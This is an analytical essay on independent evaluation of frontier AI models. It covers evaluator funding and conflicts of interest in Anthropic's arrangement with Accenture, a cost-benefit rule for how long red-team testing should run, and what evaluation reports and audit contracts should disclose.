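Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, which could do a lot to relieve the shortage of evaluators.

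Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture also creates a conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An alarming report could therefore embarrass Accenture's client and hurt the reputation of a product that Accenture's own business relies on. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one contract, but the people who run its evaluation business may depend on it.

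Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but says that neither exists yet. The most practical solution might be a fund that several developers pay into but don't control, and that chooses the evaluators. Evaluators can also rely on donations, as METR does. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR's account of its pilot shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even without taking a developer's money, because it can't do its work without the developer's cooperation.

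### When to stop testing

A manager can decide whether to continue by comparing what another day of testing is worth with what it costs. Let hᵢ be the harm avoided by finding flaw i before release, and c the cost of a day's delay. The chance of finding flaw i for the first time on day t is about λᵢe^(−λᵢt), so testing should continue as long as

Σ hᵢλᵢe^(−λᵢt) > c

The left-hand side is the slope of the discovery curve, with each flaw weighted by the harm it would do. If someone would find and fix the flaw soon after release, hᵢ includes only the harm done before the fix. If the developer would ignore the finding, hᵢ is zero. The cost c includes lost revenue, the evaluators' pay and the benefits users go without.

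Suppose a day's delay costs $500,000 in the 140-flaw example. The table shows how much harm another day of testing avoids, both if every flaw would do $1 million of harm and if each of the 100 rare flaws would do $10 million.

| | Day 5 | Day 20 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New findings per day | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Harm avoided per day, all flaws equal | $1.8 million | $0.74 million | $0.25 million |
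| Harm avoided per day, rare flaws worse | $3.6 million | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |

If all the flaws are equally harmful, the testers should stop after about 31 days. If the rare ones are ten times worse, continuing to test is worthwhile for almost two years, even though the testers find the same flaws at the same pace. In that case, new findings per day fall by 86% between days 5 and 60, but the harm avoided per day falls by only 48%. In practice, the developer would do better to find a faster method, restrict who can use the model, or add safeguards that reduce the harm than to run the same tests for two years.

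#### Diminishing returns and short reviews

Another day of review can be worth more than it costs even though, as people who defend short reviews correctly point out, each extra day tends to find fewer flaws than the last. In the equal-harm case, ending the review on day 5 saves $500,000 but gives up $1.8 million of avoided harm. People who defend short reviews this way also usually count findings without considering how serious they are, and their argument applies only to the current method. If a team has stopped finding anything, the developer may get more from bringing in a different team than from launching earlier.

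A short review is sometimes right. If each of the 140 flaws would do only $100,000 of harm, the testers should stop within the first day. Flaws might do that little harm in a minor update to a model whose worst failures are merely embarrassing.

Nobody knows the real values of hᵢ and λᵢ, but evaluators can still put an upper limit on the expected benefit of another day of review. If they find nothing severe in ten days, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3 severe findings a day, assuming a constant rate. If each severe problem would do $10 million of harm, another day could prevent up to $3 million of expected harm. The true figure is probably lower, but finding nothing severe in ten days doesn't show that another day would be wasted.

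Looking only one day ahead can also mislead when testers are building towards a success, as they probably were in Anthropic's public challenge. It is better to estimate what another week or two of testing would reveal and compare that with what the same money could achieve in other ways.

Who applies the rule also matters. A developer bears much of the cost of delay, while other people suffer much of the harm. If the developer pays the whole $500,000 a day but counts only a tenth of the harm, then in the case where the rare flaws are worse, it would stop testing on the third day instead of after almost two years. This is a strong argument for letting someone other than the developer set the minimum length of a review.

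### What a report should disclose

If two teams test a model for ten days and report no severe findings, readers can't judge that result unless they know how the teams reached it. The table shows what a report could tell them in a few lines.

| Disclosure | Example | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 400 person-hours and 12,000 attempts | How the review compares with others of the same length |
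| Dated findings | 9 minor flaws in days 1–5 and 3 in days 6–10 | Whether new findings were still arriving at the end |
| Overlap between testers | Teams found 8 and 7, with 3 in common | Roughly how many flaws remain |
| Exclusions | No web access; English only; no internal use | Which failures the teams could not have found |
| Harness and budget | Name of the harness; 5 million tokens per attempt | Whether better elicitation might change the result |

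The overlap suggests there are about 19 minor flaws, of which the teams found 12, and the real number is probably higher. The Codex-Max evaluation showed that the details of the harness are just as important for a capability test.

Evaluators should also disclose who paid them, whether the developer could veto or edit the report, and whether it removed anything important. METR's reviews now open with a statement about redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues also described their access there. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods. Cotra acknowledges that the appendix left out METR's prompts and code, but it still gave readers much more to work with than a conclusion alone.

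Evaluators can take most of this from their logs with little extra work. A detailed list of exclusions could help attackers by showing them what nobody had tested. The public version could therefore say, for example, that the teams tested few languages, and only the private version would list them. A developer may also object that readers will misuse the numbers, perhaps by assuming that a model is worse because its team found more flaws. Some readers will, but those who see only "no severe findings" can make worse mistakes.

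Contracts can prevent these disclosures. OpenAI's published terms for outside assessors require written approval to publish, so before they start, assessors should agree with the developer on what they will disclose. Otherwise, they will have to negotiate after the developer knows the results.

Readers also need to know how closely the evaluators could look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this, ranging from a time-limited examination of one system to continuous checks of the company, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Publishing the level would let readers compare audits quickly, but they would still need the dated findings to see whether the auditors had stopped too early.

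In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Hiring an auditor doesn't settle how long it will test, what it may examine or what it can publish, so auditors should get those terms into their contracts.
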